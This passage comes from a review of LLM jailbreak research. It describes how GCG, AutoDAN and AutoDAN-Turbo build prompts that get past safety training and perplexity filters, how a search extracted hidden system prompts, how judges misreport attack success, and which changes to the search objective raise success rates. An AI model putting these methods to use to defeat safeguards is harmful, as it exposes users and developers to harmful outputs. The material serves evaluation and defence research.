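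Liu and colleagues speculate that using a gradient makes GCG exploit quirks of one model's tokens, while meaningful sentences exploit weaknesses that many models share. Their comparison can't show whether this is right, because genetic AutoDAN also started from a prompt that people had already found to work on several models.

AutoDAN's prompts also transferred to new requests. When the researchers reused each prompt on the next 20 requests in AdvBench, it worked 28.1% of the time on Llama-2, compared with 12.9% for GCG's prompts. On Vicuna, the rates were 81.0% and 30.6%. AdvBench is repetitive, so some of the new requests were probably similar to the original one.

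#### The test against a perplexity filter

To test stealth, Liu and colleagues used a filter modelled on Jain and colleagues' filter, with a threshold set from the plain AdvBench requests. The filter did not change genetic AutoDAN's success rates on any of the three models, but it reduced GCG's keyword rate to 39.2% on Vicuna, 40.6% on Guanaco and zero on Llama-2.

The filter weakened GCG less on the two easier models than the high average perplexity of its prompts would suggest, evidently because some of those prompts stayed under the threshold. For genetic AutoDAN, the test shows only that its prompts have lower perplexity than the highest-perplexity request in AdvBench.

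Rewording the prompt before it reaches the model was a better defence. On 100 requests to Vicuna, paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 cut GCG's keyword rate from 97% to 6%, because the paraphraser usually dropped the gibberish. Genetic AutoDAN's rate fell from 97% to 68%. Its prompts work through their meaning, which a paraphrase is supposed to keep.

### Writing a readable prompt from scratch

Gradient AutoDAN addresses the problem that Jain and colleagues could not solve when they added a perplexity term to GCG. GCG revises a suffix of fixed length, one position at a time. Changing a word near the beginning can make the later words no longer fit, so few single changes keep the whole text readable. Zhu and colleagues instead write from left to right, as a language model does. They keep each token once they have chosen it, so the next one only has to fit the text before it.

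They score each candidate for the next token by two things, how likely it makes the target continuation and how naturally it follows the text so far:

score = *w* × log P(target continuation | text so far + token) + log P(token | text so far)

The weight *w* sets how much the target counts. Like GCG, the program works in two steps. It first shortlists tokens by adding the readability term to a rough, gradient-based estimate of the target term. Then it computes the exact score for each token on the list and draws one at random, favouring higher scores. It repeats both steps at the same position until the leading candidate comes up again, then moves on to the next position. The shortlist has to account for readability because when Zhu and colleagues used the gradient alone, the list contained almost no readable tokens, which left no good candidates for the second step.

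Because AutoDAN adds the weighted target term to each token's log-probability, the target has the most influence where the language allows many continuations, and grammar decides where it does not. Zhu and colleagues did not need a separate rule for this. For example, many words could follow "Serve the loaf with". If "butter" has a probability of 0.10 and "soup" 0.05, their log-probabilities differ by only 0.69, so a 1-point advantage on the weighted target term gives "soup" the higher total. After "Leave the dough to ri", nearly the only sensible continuation is "se". If "se" has a probability of 0.95 and some other token 0.0001, the gap is about 9.2, and a 1-point advantage is far too small to close it.

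The resulting suffixes resemble what people write by hand. Some set the request in a fictional world, ask for the answer in another language, or prescribe a detailed format. AutoDAN produced these tactics from the two objectives alone, without any examples. Zhu and colleagues connect them to two explanations from earlier research, that safety training may not cover unusual settings and that a model's tendency to follow detailed instructions may compete with its training to refuse.

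#### Results with and without filters

Zhu and colleagues searched for one suffix that would work across 25 AdvBench requests and tested it on the next 25. On Vicuna-7B, gradient AutoDAN succeeded on 88.0% of the new requests and GCG on 96.4%, counting as a success any answer that did not begin with a known refusal phrase. They then added a perplexity filter, with a threshold that would wrongly block 10% of a sample of more than 20,000 real user prompts. With the filter, gradient AutoDAN still succeeded on 88.0% of requests, while GCG fell to zero and a version of GCG with a perplexity term fell from 86.9% to 21.1%.

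AutoDAN's suffixes for Vicuna had an average perplexity of 12, while the median user prompt scored 126. To bring the attack's success rate below 60%, the filter would have to block over 90% of ordinary prompts. A filter that also flags text for being too predictable, like the second of NVIDIA's tests, might catch suffixes with such low scores. The scores were probably low partly because the filter used Vicuna-13B, a larger version of the model whose probabilities guided the writing. Suffixes written with Guanaco and Pythia, another open-weight model, scored 42 and 63 under the same filter, still well below the median.

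The readable suffixes also transferred better to new requests when trained on only one. On Vicuna, gradient AutoDAN's suffix worked on 77.6% of 25 other requests, compared with 44.0% for GCG.

The transfer test used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure service in 2023, with one content filter on the prompt and another on the answer. Fluency did not help with the prompt filter, which let through 79.4% of gradient AutoDAN's prompts and 90.0% of GCG's, but it helped a lot against the model's own refusals. Of all gradient AutoDAN's attempts on GPT-3.5, 66.1% got past both the prompt filter and the model's refusals, and 58.9% also passed the answer filter. For GCG, these figures were 16.7% and 12.8%. On GPT-4, 28.9% of gradient AutoDAN's attempts and none of GCG's got past both filters and the model's refusals.

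These rates are probably somewhat too high, though the amount depends on the model. Zhu and colleagues labelled 600 answers by hand and found that matching refusal phrases overstated success by 9% to 15%.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that jailbreaking Llama-2 with readable prompts remained difficult for their method, gradient AutoDAN, while genetic methods did it with high success rates. But genetic methods need hand-written prompts to start from, which Zhu and colleagues suspect limits the variety of prompts they can find.

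#### A target that is part of the prize

In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues used the same search to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. Instead of "Sure, here is", they used the first 16 tokens of those instructions as the target continuation. They ran the search on 25 chatbots whose instructions they knew and tested the resulting prompt on 25 others. They counted a success only if the whole answer closely matched the hidden text. The prompt succeeded in 95.6% of cases on Vicuna-7B and 77.8% on Vicuna-13B, while asking directly worked in 2% of cases on both.

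The opening in this task is part of what the attacker wants, and a model that has started copying a text will usually continue. An affirmative target is not connected to the rest of the answer in this way.

### AutoDAN-Turbo and scored answers

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), which came a year after genetic AutoDAN and shares its lead author, does not use a target continuation. One language model writes a jailbreak prompt and sends it to the model under attack. A third model then scores the answer from 1, for no alignment with the malicious request, to 10, for full compliance. The first model tries again until the score passes a threshold or the attempts run out. The method needs only the attacked model's text output, not its parameters or output probabilities.

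A ten-point scale gives a search more information than a judge's yes or no, but it is still much coarser than the target loss. AutoDAN-Turbo gets more information from each attempt by recording what improved the score. When one prompt scores higher than another, an additional model compares the two, describes what the better one did differently, and saves the description in a library of strategies, along with the attacked model's answer to the weaker prompt. If the attacked model later gives a similar answer, the program retrieves the strategy that helped before.

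AutoDAN-Turbo's prompts are readable because a language model writes them, although no part of the method measures perplexity. Its predecessor, which used a genetic algorithm, also produced fluent prompts because of the way it changed them.

*AutoDAN-Turbo* reports results on HarmBench's 400 text requests, judged by HarmBench's classifier. Averaged over eight models, the method succeeded on 57.7% of requests. Rainbow Teaming, the best of five other methods that needed only the model's answers, reached 33.1%. AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate ranged from 34.3% on Llama-2-7B-Chat to 88.5% on a 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. In a wider comparison, a version with a smaller attacking model reached only 1.6% on Claude 2.1.

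The strategy library had an advantage in this test because the program had already gone through the same HarmBench requests five times while building it. This advantage seems to have mattered little, since success fell by less than 4% on a separate collection of requests that wasn't used to build the library.

The wider comparison also includes HarmBench results for the original genetic method, which differ sharply from the 2023 AdvBench results. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, genetic AutoDAN had beaten GCG by 61% to 45% on AdvBench, but on HarmBench it succeeded on only 0.5% of requests, compared with 32.5% for GCG. On Vicuna-7B, the two methods performed about equally on HarmBench, at 66.0% for genetic AutoDAN and 65.5% for GCG. HarmBench's requests are harder and more varied, and its judge counts only harmful answers as successes, whereas the keyword list used with AdvBench counted any response without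 a refusal. The attack may also have been run differently. The figures don't show how much each of these differences contributed to the change.

*AutoDAN-Turbo* also reports the StrongREJECT score of Souly and colleagues, which grades the quality of the help in an answer from 0 to 1. The method averaged 0.25 over the same eight models, nearly twice Rainbow Teaming's 0.13. That average is low, given that HarmBench's classifier counted the attack as successful more than half the time.

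## The difference between complying and giving a harmful answer

A model can go along with a harmful request without giving a harmful answer. It may stop after agreeing to help, answer a different question or make things up. Judges differ in whether they count these responses as successes, so a reported success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

### Four outcomes

*AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) sorts a model's answers to harmful requests into four outcomes. Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse bread recipes, and someone asks for one.

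- In a refusal, the model declines directly, for example with "I can't help with baking."
- An incomplete answer starts to comply but delivers nothing. It might end after "Sure, here is a recipe for bread", or go on to say that the model cannot share recipes.
- An unfaithful answer has content, but the content is off-topic, vague, sarcastic or unrealistic. It might be a recipe for modelling clay, or advice to sing to the flour until it rises.
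- A complete and faithful answer is on topic, detailed and realistic. It gives quantities, steps and an oven temperature.

Zhu and colleagues count only the complete and faithful answer as a success. The line between a refusal and an incomplete answer is partly a convention, since a model that says "Sure" and then declines has in effect refused. A realistic answer need not be correct, so a recipe with a plausible but wrong oven temperature could still pass.

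### How three common judges treat them

The table shows how each judge should treat the four outcomes if it works as designed.

| Outcome | Refusal-phrase matching | HarmBench classifier | StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Failure, if the wording is on the list | Failure | 0 |
| Incomplete answer | Success, unless a listed phrase follows | Failure | Near 0 |
| Unfaithful answer | Success | Failure if off-topic, success if a clear attempt | Depends on how specific and convincing it is |
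| Complete and faithful answer | Success, unless it contains a listed phrase | Success | Near 1 |

Refusal-phrase matching, which genetic AutoDAN's keyword rate uses, searches the answer for stock phrases without comparing it to the request. It can miss even a plain refusal. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) describes a model that was asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent. The model responded with a warning to parents to keep detergent away from their children. Because the warning did not begin with a listed phrase, the matcher counted it as a successful jailbreak.

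The success rate also depends on the length limit for the model's answers. Mazeika and colleagues found that varying this limit alone could change phrase-matching success rates by up to 30%, presumably because a short limit cuts off answers before a refusal phrase appears. They fixed the limit at 512 tokens for HarmBench.

HarmBench's classifier is a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, fine-tuned to give a yes or no. An answer counts as a success if the model did what the request asked or clearly tried to. Code that doesn't run can still count if the request was for a program. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate the strength of a model's safety training from its skill. They also tested candidate classifiers on three kinds of unusual answer: an initial refusal followed by help, a random harmless paragraph, and help with a different harmful request. Many of the classifiers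 used in earlier work did badly on these.

StrongREJECT gives a language model a written rubric. The judging model reasons about the answer, decides whether it is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. Subtracting 1 from each rating and dividing by 4 puts both on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is then

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise.

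Suppose the answer to the bread request confidently explains that one mixes flour, water and yeast, lets the dough rise and bakes it, but gives no quantities, times or temperatures. A judge might rate it 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness. Rescaled to 0.25 and 0.75, these ratings average to a score of 0.5. Phrase matching counts the answer as a full success. The HarmBench classifier would probably count it as a success too, since the answer is clearly an attempt to comply.

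Because the score is an average, a high rating can offset a low one. A fully convincing answer with no specifics, rated 5 and 1, also scores 0.5, though it would be of little use.

### Agreement with human readers

Souly and colleagues compared StrongREJECT and seven other judges with human ratings. They ran 17 jailbreak methods on 60 requests and four models. They included one model without safety training to ensure that some answers would be harmful. Five people rated each of the 1,361 answers from 1 to 5, and the median, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was the reference score.

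| Judge | Bias | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | 0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| OpenAI moderation tool | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.900 |

Bias is the average of the judge's score minus the human score, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. The average error uses only the size of each error, not its direction. The rank correlation, computed for GPT-3.5 Turbo, compares the judge's ranking of the jailbreak methods with the human ranking. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, made mostly so that researchers can run it on their own hardware, is a small Gemma model trained on about 15,000 answers.

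Phrase matching scored answers too high by almost half the scale. For anyone comparing attacks, a worse problem than this bias is that the methods it ranked highly tended to do poorly with human readers. Souly and colleagues attribute this mismatch to prompts that overcome refusals but also make the model less capable.

The HarmBench classifier did almost as well as StrongREJECT, although its only outputs are yes and no. Most of the improvement over phrase matching therefore seems to come from judging the answer in light of the request, and little from a finer scale. The scale should matter most for answers that people rated at least partly harmful. On these, the average error was 0.196 for the rubric, 0.239 for HarmBench and 0.244 for the fine-tuned StrongREJECT, so only the rubric, one of the two graded judges, did better than HarmBench.

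#### Where the judges did worse

The models in that test date mostly from 2023. Zhu and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 with 50 AdvBench requests and labelled 800 answers by hand. About 10% of the attacks on Gemma-2 really succeeded, but existing judges gave rates of up to nearly 40%.

The judges wrongly rated some incomplete and unfaithful answers as harmful, but made no such mistakes on direct refusals. Incomplete and unfaithful answers made up most of Gemma-2's output and a much smaller share of Llama-2's. In one case, the model appeared to comply but treated the request as a question about gardening. The HarmBench classifier and the JailbreakBench judge both labeled the answer unsafe, and the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge scored it 0.93. Another answer stopped after repeating the request. StrongREJECT scored it 0.13, but the other two judges again labeled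 it unsafe.

On Llama-2, all three judges agreed with the human labels at least 93% of the time. On Gemma-2, agreement fell to 76% for HarmBench, 77% for JailbreakBench and 82.5% for StrongREJECT. Even the StrongREJECT figure is inflated, because Zhu and colleagues converted its scores to yes or no using the threshold that worked best on these same answers. Since about 10% of the attacks truly succeeded, a judge that labeled every attack a failure would have agreed with the human labels about 90% of the time.

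Zhu and colleagues then wrote their own judge, a prompt for Llama-3.1-70B that stresses completeness and faithfulness. They had to prefill its verdicts with an agreeing phrase because the model sometimes refused to evaluate sensitive answers. The judge reached 86% agreement on Gemma-2, better than the other judges but below 90%.

### How errors distort a success rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula that explains why a low true rate is so easy to inflate. For one answer per request, the rate a judge will report on average is

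reported rate = *t* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

where *t* is the share of real successes that the judge catches and *f* is the share of failures that it wrongly flags.

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, measured these error rates for four judges on 100 answers that people had already labelled, half of them harmful. The HarmBench classifier caught 88% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 22% of the harmless ones. At those rates, an attack that actually succeeds 60% of the time would appear to succeed 62% of the time. An attack that succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed 29% of the time, and one that never works would still appear to succeed 22% of the time.

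A judge's errors also distort comparisons between models. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two models on which attacks truly succeed 50% of the time, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The reported success rates could still be 46% and 60% if the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on one model, but catches 90% and flags 30% on the other. Error rates do differ between models in practice. In a study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, two judges often mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

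Judges can miss harm as well. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite the 100 answers as stories, and a human annotator confirmed that this didn't change their harmfulness. The HarmBench classifier then missed 36% of the 50 harmful answers, up from 12%. WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original answers, missed 12%, up from 2%. When the researchers added harmless text before and after each answer, WildGuard missed every harmful one. Judges may therefore underestimate the success rate of an attack that sets the request in a fictional world, if the answers are also written as fiction.

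#### Choosing among many answers

Many experiments count a request as a success if the judge flags any of several answers as harmful, which gives the judge more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, the probability that it flags at least one of 100 harmless answers is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a case where this seems to have happened. In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N had the highest success rate. This attack randomly changes the spelling of a request and tries up to 10,000 versions. After the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged answers that people also considered harmful, Best-of-N had the lowest rate.

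The study draws on 6,642 human labels for answers from four open-weight models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four widely used judges did little better than chance. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy was as low as 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to unmodified requests. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label, so a panel of judges would not have solved the problem.

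These accuracies apply only to answers that the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge had already scored above 0.5, because the researchers saved money by having people label only those. Every harmless answer in the sample was therefore one that StrongREJECT had wrongly rated as harmful, and most easy refusals were missing. The accuracies are still relevant to success rates, which count the answers that a judge has flagged, but they don't cover harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed.

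### The same attacks under different judges

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B with 50 AdvBench requests. They scored the answers with phrase matching, a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of answers, and the StrongREJECT rubric with Qwen3-30B as the judging model. They counted a rubric score above 0.5 as a success. The table shows their results averaged over the three models.

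| Success rate (%) | Phrase matching | Preference classifier | StrongREJECT rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR (a second model revises the prompt) | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| Rewriting (the attacked model rephrases the request) | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| GCG | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| DeepInception (nested science fiction) | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
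| Genetic AutoDAN | 63.3 | 6.7 | 36.7 |
| PAP (persuasion techniques) | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| Examples of harmful exchanges placed before the request | 14.0 | 1.3 | 15.3 |

Apart from the last row, the order under the StrongREJECT rubric is almost exactly the reverse of the order under phrase matching. This happens because an answer can contain no refusal phrase and still give no help. For translation, Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final answers from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

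Genetic AutoDAN and GCG score nearly the same under phrase matching, but genetic AutoDAN scores ten points higher under the rubric. Phrase matching counted all 50 of Vicuna's answers to genetic AutoDAN's prompts as successes, while the rubric counted 32 and the preference classifier two.

The table is better evidence about judges than about attacks. GCG and genetic AutoDAN got one answer per request, while rewriting could get up to 25. Qwen3-30B also wrote the persuasive prompts it later judged, which may have helped PAP rank first. Nguyen and colleagues did not check the Qwen judge systematically against human labels. In a separate test, they sent Llama 2 each request 100 times without any attack. Every request got at least one answer without a refusal phrase, and the Qwen judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests. One person's informal reading put the figure at 42%. Some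 of the answers that passed were incoherent text containing words from the request.

#### One rubric, different judging models

The score also depends on the model that applies the rubric. Souly and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, which gave answers that people considered completely harmless an average score of only 0.039. Davis and colleagues gave the same rubric to three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. On refusals, where the correct score is 0, these models' scores were off by an average of about 0.30. The formula sets the score to zero only if the judging model classifies the answer as a refusal, and these small models often failed to do so.

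Davis and colleagues also asked the three models directly whether an answer complied with the request. For one improved version of GCG, the reported success rate was 6% with Qwen 3.5 and 88% with Gemma 4. Each attack run also used the same model as a judge during the search, so the two models were judging different answers. The 82-point gap therefore reflects both how the models judged the final answers and how they influenced the search, and neither effect can be seen from one figure alone.

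In their alternative, a model sees only the answer and writes down the request it would satisfy. The model then compares this reconstruction with several decoys that resemble the original request, and the answer counts as a success if the reconstruction is the better match in most comparisons. This narrowed the range for the same attack to between 36% and 48%. The method recognised refusals almost perfectly, but its average error was 0.425 on answers that gave substantive help. Davis and colleagues accept such misses in exchange for fewer false alarms, so the method is a poor basis for calling a model safe.

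### Yes-or-no scores and graded scores

The main argument for a yes-or-no score is that it makes results easier to compare. A success rate of 30% means that the judge accepted an answer for 30 requests in 100. An average StrongREJECT score of 0.3 could mean that the model fully answered three requests in ten, or that it gave weak answers to all of them. A fixed open-weight classifier, such as HarmBench's, also lets other researchers repeat the measurement years later, whereas a provider may change or withdraw a commercial model.

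Mazeika and colleagues' reason for counting attempts adds to this case. A weak model that writes broken code in response to a harmful request has failed to refuse, just like a strong model that writes working code. Scoring usefulness would make the weak model look safer only because it is less skilled. A developer who wants to know whether safety training held therefore needs to measure whether the model attempted the task.

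A yes-or-no verdict on each answer is not enough to make attack success rates comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison in which one method had a success rate of 89% and GCG had 31%. The first method had 392 answers per request to choose from, while GCG had one. If each answer had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent tries would succeed 98% of the time. They recommend that researchers define success precisely, compare rates that measure the same thing, and report the judge's errors separately for each model and attack.

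A graded score is closer to what an attacker gets because it can separate a vague outline from full instructions, which a yes-or-no judge may count as the same. Researchers often give up this advantage by turning the score into a yes or no, and they use different thresholds. Zhu and colleagues used 0.6, while Nguyen and colleagues and Davis and colleagues required more than 0.5. The vague bread recipe, which scored exactly 0.5, would fail under either rule.

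Nguyen and colleagues would report compliance, the severity of the harm and the cost of the attack separately. Zhu and colleagues added a judge that compares two answers to the same request and picks the more harmful one. This comparison needs no fixed threshold, which helps with topics such as misinformation, where developers disagree about what counts as harmful. But the result is only relative, so an attack can win most of its comparisons against a weak reference answer without producing anything useful.

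## Why the target continuation is an imperfect stand-in for harm

Judges score finished answers, but GCG and both AutoDAN methods use the target loss to choose between prompts, and that loss depends only on how the answer begins.

### The ideal objective

In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu and colleagues write down the loss an attacker would use if a program could compute it. Let *H* be the set of all harmful answers to a request that are complete and faithful. The ideal loss of a prompt *x* is

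L(ideal) = −log Σ P(*y* | *x*), summed over every answer *y* in *H*

The sum is the probability that the model gives a harmful answer in any wording. No program can compute it exactly, because *H* is too large to list. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^901 texts of 200 tokens, and even a tiny fraction of them is too many for any computer to go through.

A program could estimate the sum by sampling answers and having a judge label them, but it would have to do this for every candidate prompt and could easily miss rare successes. If a prompt leads to harm once in a thousand answers, about nine in ten batches of 100 answers will contain no harmful ones, and the prompt will appear not to work.

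The target loss replaces the sum with the probability of a single opening, which is itself a sum over all answers that start with that opening. This second sum therefore includes harmless answers that start with "Sure, here is" and leaves out harmful answers that start some other way. Zhu and colleagues call the objective misspecified, because a prompt can meet it fully without producing what the attacker wants. They also call it overconstrained, because requiring one wording when many would work makes it harder to meet.

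Both faults are visible if one splits the probability of a harmful answer by how the answer opens:

P(harm) = P(opening) × P(harm | opening) + P(other opening) × P(harm | other opening)

P(harm | opening) is the share of answers with the chosen opening that are harmful. The target loss measures only P(opening).

Two prompts might ask for the bread recipe that a model has learned to refuse. The first makes the model open with "Sure, here" with probability 0.486, as in the earlier example, and a real recipe follows 10% of the time. The probability of getting a recipe this way is 0.486 × 0.1, or about 0.049. The second prompt produces the opening with probability 0.2, but a recipe follows 70% of the time, which gives 0.14, nearly three times as much. The target losses are 0.72 and 1.61, so a program that compares losses keeps the first prompt, even though it is less likely to produce a recipe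 this way.

Attackers use the target loss anyway because they expect agreement to make help more likely, as Zhou, Huang and colleagues explain in *Don't Say No* (2024). A search built on this idea relies on three premises:

- An agreeing opening leads to a harmful answer.
- A lower target loss means more success.
- One opening suits every model.

### What follows an agreeing opening

When Qi and colleagues prefilled the first tokens of real harmful answers, the share of harmful continuations rose above 50%. This seems to support the idea that harm follows agreement, but the prefilled tokens can contain more than an agreement.

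Zhu and colleagues prefilled the responses of Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 with the standard opening, "Sure, here is" followed by the request. Direct refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than under GCG because the models often gave incomplete or unfaithful answers. A weak search cannot explain these failures, because prefilling reduces the target loss to zero without any search.

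The same two kinds of answer account for many of GCG's failures. The table shows the outcomes of GCG attacks with the standard target on 50 AdvBench requests, as classified by Zhu and colleagues' judge.

| Outcome (%) | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 72.3 | 45.6 | 48.3 | 4.0 |
| Incomplete answer | 0.0 | 22.1 | 16.8 | 17.0 |
| Unfaithful answer | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.1 | 67.8 |
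| Complete and faithful answer | 13.0 | 12.8 | 16.8 | 11.2 |

The success rates are close, but attacks fail on the two models in different ways. Llama-2 mostly refuses, so the attacker's main task is getting past the refusal. Gemma-2 rarely refuses but usually gives nothing useful. Zhu and colleagues suspect, from the models' behaviour, that developers trained the newer models on the standard openings, either to avoid them or to correct course after producing them.

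Letting GCG write the whole prompt instead of only a suffix removed most of the remaining refusals. On Gemma-2, 0.7% of the answers were then refusals, and only 7.4% were complete and faithful. On Llama-3.1, 3.0% were refusals and 47.0% were complete and faithful. When the model did not refuse, an attacker was therefore far more likely to get a complete and faithful answer from Llama-3.1 than from Gemma-2. Prompts written entirely by GCG need not contain the request, which makes unfaithful answers more likely than usual.

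Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, sampled many answers to the prompt from every step of an attack and scored their harmfulness with StrongREJECT. The scores tended to form clusters: refusals below 0.1, compliant but incomplete or irrelevant answers between about 0.3 and 0.5, and harmful answers above 0.5. During GCG attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, refusals became rarer as the search went on, but the remaining answers were no more likely to be highly harmful than before.

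Beyer and colleagues first blamed the affirmative target, which doesn't reward any harm that follows the model's agreement. But they then saw very similar curves for a version of GCG that uses a judge's verdicts on the answers, and could not explain why. Their result shows what GCG achieves on this model, but not that the choice of target is the cause.

A GCG suffix also appears to do more than produce the opening. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) combined prefilling with GCG suffixes on Gemma 2. Prefilling was more successful with many of these suffixes than with a meaningless row of exclamation marks, even though the agreeing words were already in place in both cases. This may be compatible with Beyer and colleagues' finding, because a suffix could stop the model from turning back to a refusal after a prefilled opening without making answers that already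 comply more harmful.

### Whether a lower loss means more success

The broadest evidence for the target loss comes from *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), which compared 14 search methods on four open-weight models, including Gemma-4 from 2026. Each method was tested on 15 harmful requests, with three runs per request and the same compute limit. A language model wrote the targets, which were varied openings that agreed to the request. Methods that reached lower losses also tended to draw more harmful answers, as scored by StrongREJECT, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

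That comparison covers whole methods, some of them very weak, and shows that a search that cannot lower the loss will usually fail. The loss is a poorer guide for choosing between prompts within one search, which an attacker also has to do.

Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, ran GCG on 30 AdvBench requests with Llama-2-7B-Chat and tested every candidate suffix, not just the lowest-loss one that GCG would keep. The lowest-loss suffix worked on 20% of the requests, while at least one candidate worked on 77%. Much of this difference comes from having up to 256,000 tries instead of one. On requests where at least one suffix worked, an average of about 12,300 different suffixes did, or roughly one candidate in twenty, so choosing by loss was better than choosing at random. In the one search that Liao and Sun plot, suffixes with lower losses were more likely to work, but some with low losses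 failed and many with higher losses worked.

Zhou and colleagues saw the same thing in a 500-step pilot run, where neither the most successful suffix overall nor the most successful one from the last step had the lowest loss.

#### Averaging over tokens

One cause is that the loss sums a score for each target token, computed as if the earlier target tokens were already in place, but in a real answer the model must produce those tokens itself. If it starts with "Sorry", the probability of "here" after "Sure" no longer matters.

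Suppose the target is "Sure, here is a recipe for bread", which is eight tokens if the comma counts as one. With the first prompt, "Sure" has a probability of 0.05 and each later token 0.98, for a loss of about 3.14. With the second, "Sure" has a probability of 0.6 and each later token 0.65, for a loss of about 3.53. GCG would keep the first prompt because its loss is lower, even though the model agrees only 5% of the time. With the second prompt, the model agrees 60% of the time, often in slightly different words that would serve the attacker just as well.

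Zhou and colleagues call this problem token shift. Liao and Sun found it in their own low-loss suffixes that failed, which had a much higher loss on the first token than on later ones. *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models* tracked the loss at the first, second, fourth and eighth token of the target during GCG runs. It identifies the first token as the main difficulty, although GCG weights every token equally. Alternating the search between the first token alone and the full target raised the success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 19.5% to 39.0% of HarmBench test requests, with the same 500 steps in total.

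Putting more weight on the first token helps when the model never reaches the opening, but many of the failures Zhu and colleagues describe came after the model had produced it. When they sorted GCG attacks by final loss, the attacks with lower losses led to fewer refusals but more incomplete and unfaithful answers. The total failure rate stayed above 80% even at low losses.

Doubling the suffix from 20 to 40 tokens, which gives the search more room to lower the loss, had a similar effect. Success rose from 13.0% to 26.1% on Llama-2, the model that mainly refused, but only from 12.8% to 16.4% on Llama-3. It stayed near 16.5% on Llama-3.1 and fell from 11.2% to 9.5% on Gemma-2.

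#### Averaging over requests

An attacker who wants one suffix that works on many requests usually minimises the average of the requests' target losses. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, argue that this average is unreliable because a request still adds to it after the attack on that request has succeeded. The search can then keep lowering the loss on requests where the attack already works.

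Suppose a suffix has a loss of 1 on each of eight requests, which the model now answers, and a loss of 4 on each of two that it still refuses. The average loss is 1.6. One change to the suffix halves the loss on the eight easy requests, which lowers the average to 1.2 but doesn't get the model to answer any more requests. Another change lowers the loss on one of the hard requests from 4 to 1, so the model answers it too, but the average only falls to 1.3. A search that minimizes the average loss would choose the first change, although the second is more useful.

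Xiao and colleagues replaced the average loss with a rule that also accounts for the number of requests with a low loss and the loss on the hardest requests. They also broadened the search by starting several short runs and continuing the promising ones. GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 43.7% to 78.7%.

The broader search explains part of that gain, but one comparison isolates the new rule fairly well. Success was 55.0% with the new rule during the search and the plain average for the final choice of suffix, and 78.7% with the new rule for both. Both rules use the losses on the same targets, so this improvement came from combining those losses differently.

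#### The loss as a guide for the search

*ECHO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) kept one search procedure fixed on Llama-2-7B-Chat and changed only the score that guided it. By the HarmBench classifier's count, the search succeeded on 1 of 100 requests with random scores, 8 with the probability of "Sure, here is", and 59 with a score for the harmfulness of the answer. The average StrongREJECT scores were 0.06, 0.25 and 0.79, respectively.

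The opening guided the search better than chance, but much worse than the answer did. Wu and colleagues conclude that the search that scored openings produced ones that agreed to the request but were not followed by harmful content. But they do not report how often the model gave the opening, so some of the 92 failures may have been refusals. The search that scored answers also had an advantage over the other, because it could pick the best of the many answers it had seen.

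### One opening for every model

The standard opening is much less natural for some models than for others. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Self-Tuning LLMs for Enhanced Jailbreaking Capabilities*, measured the opening's average loss on harmful requests before any attack. It was 0.79 for Guanaco-7B and 0.89 for Vicuna-7B, but 2.19 for Mistral-7B, 2.22 for Llama-2-7B and 3.13 for Llama-3-8B. Beyer and colleagues likewise describe such openings as out of distribution for many modern models, meaning the models rarely write that way.

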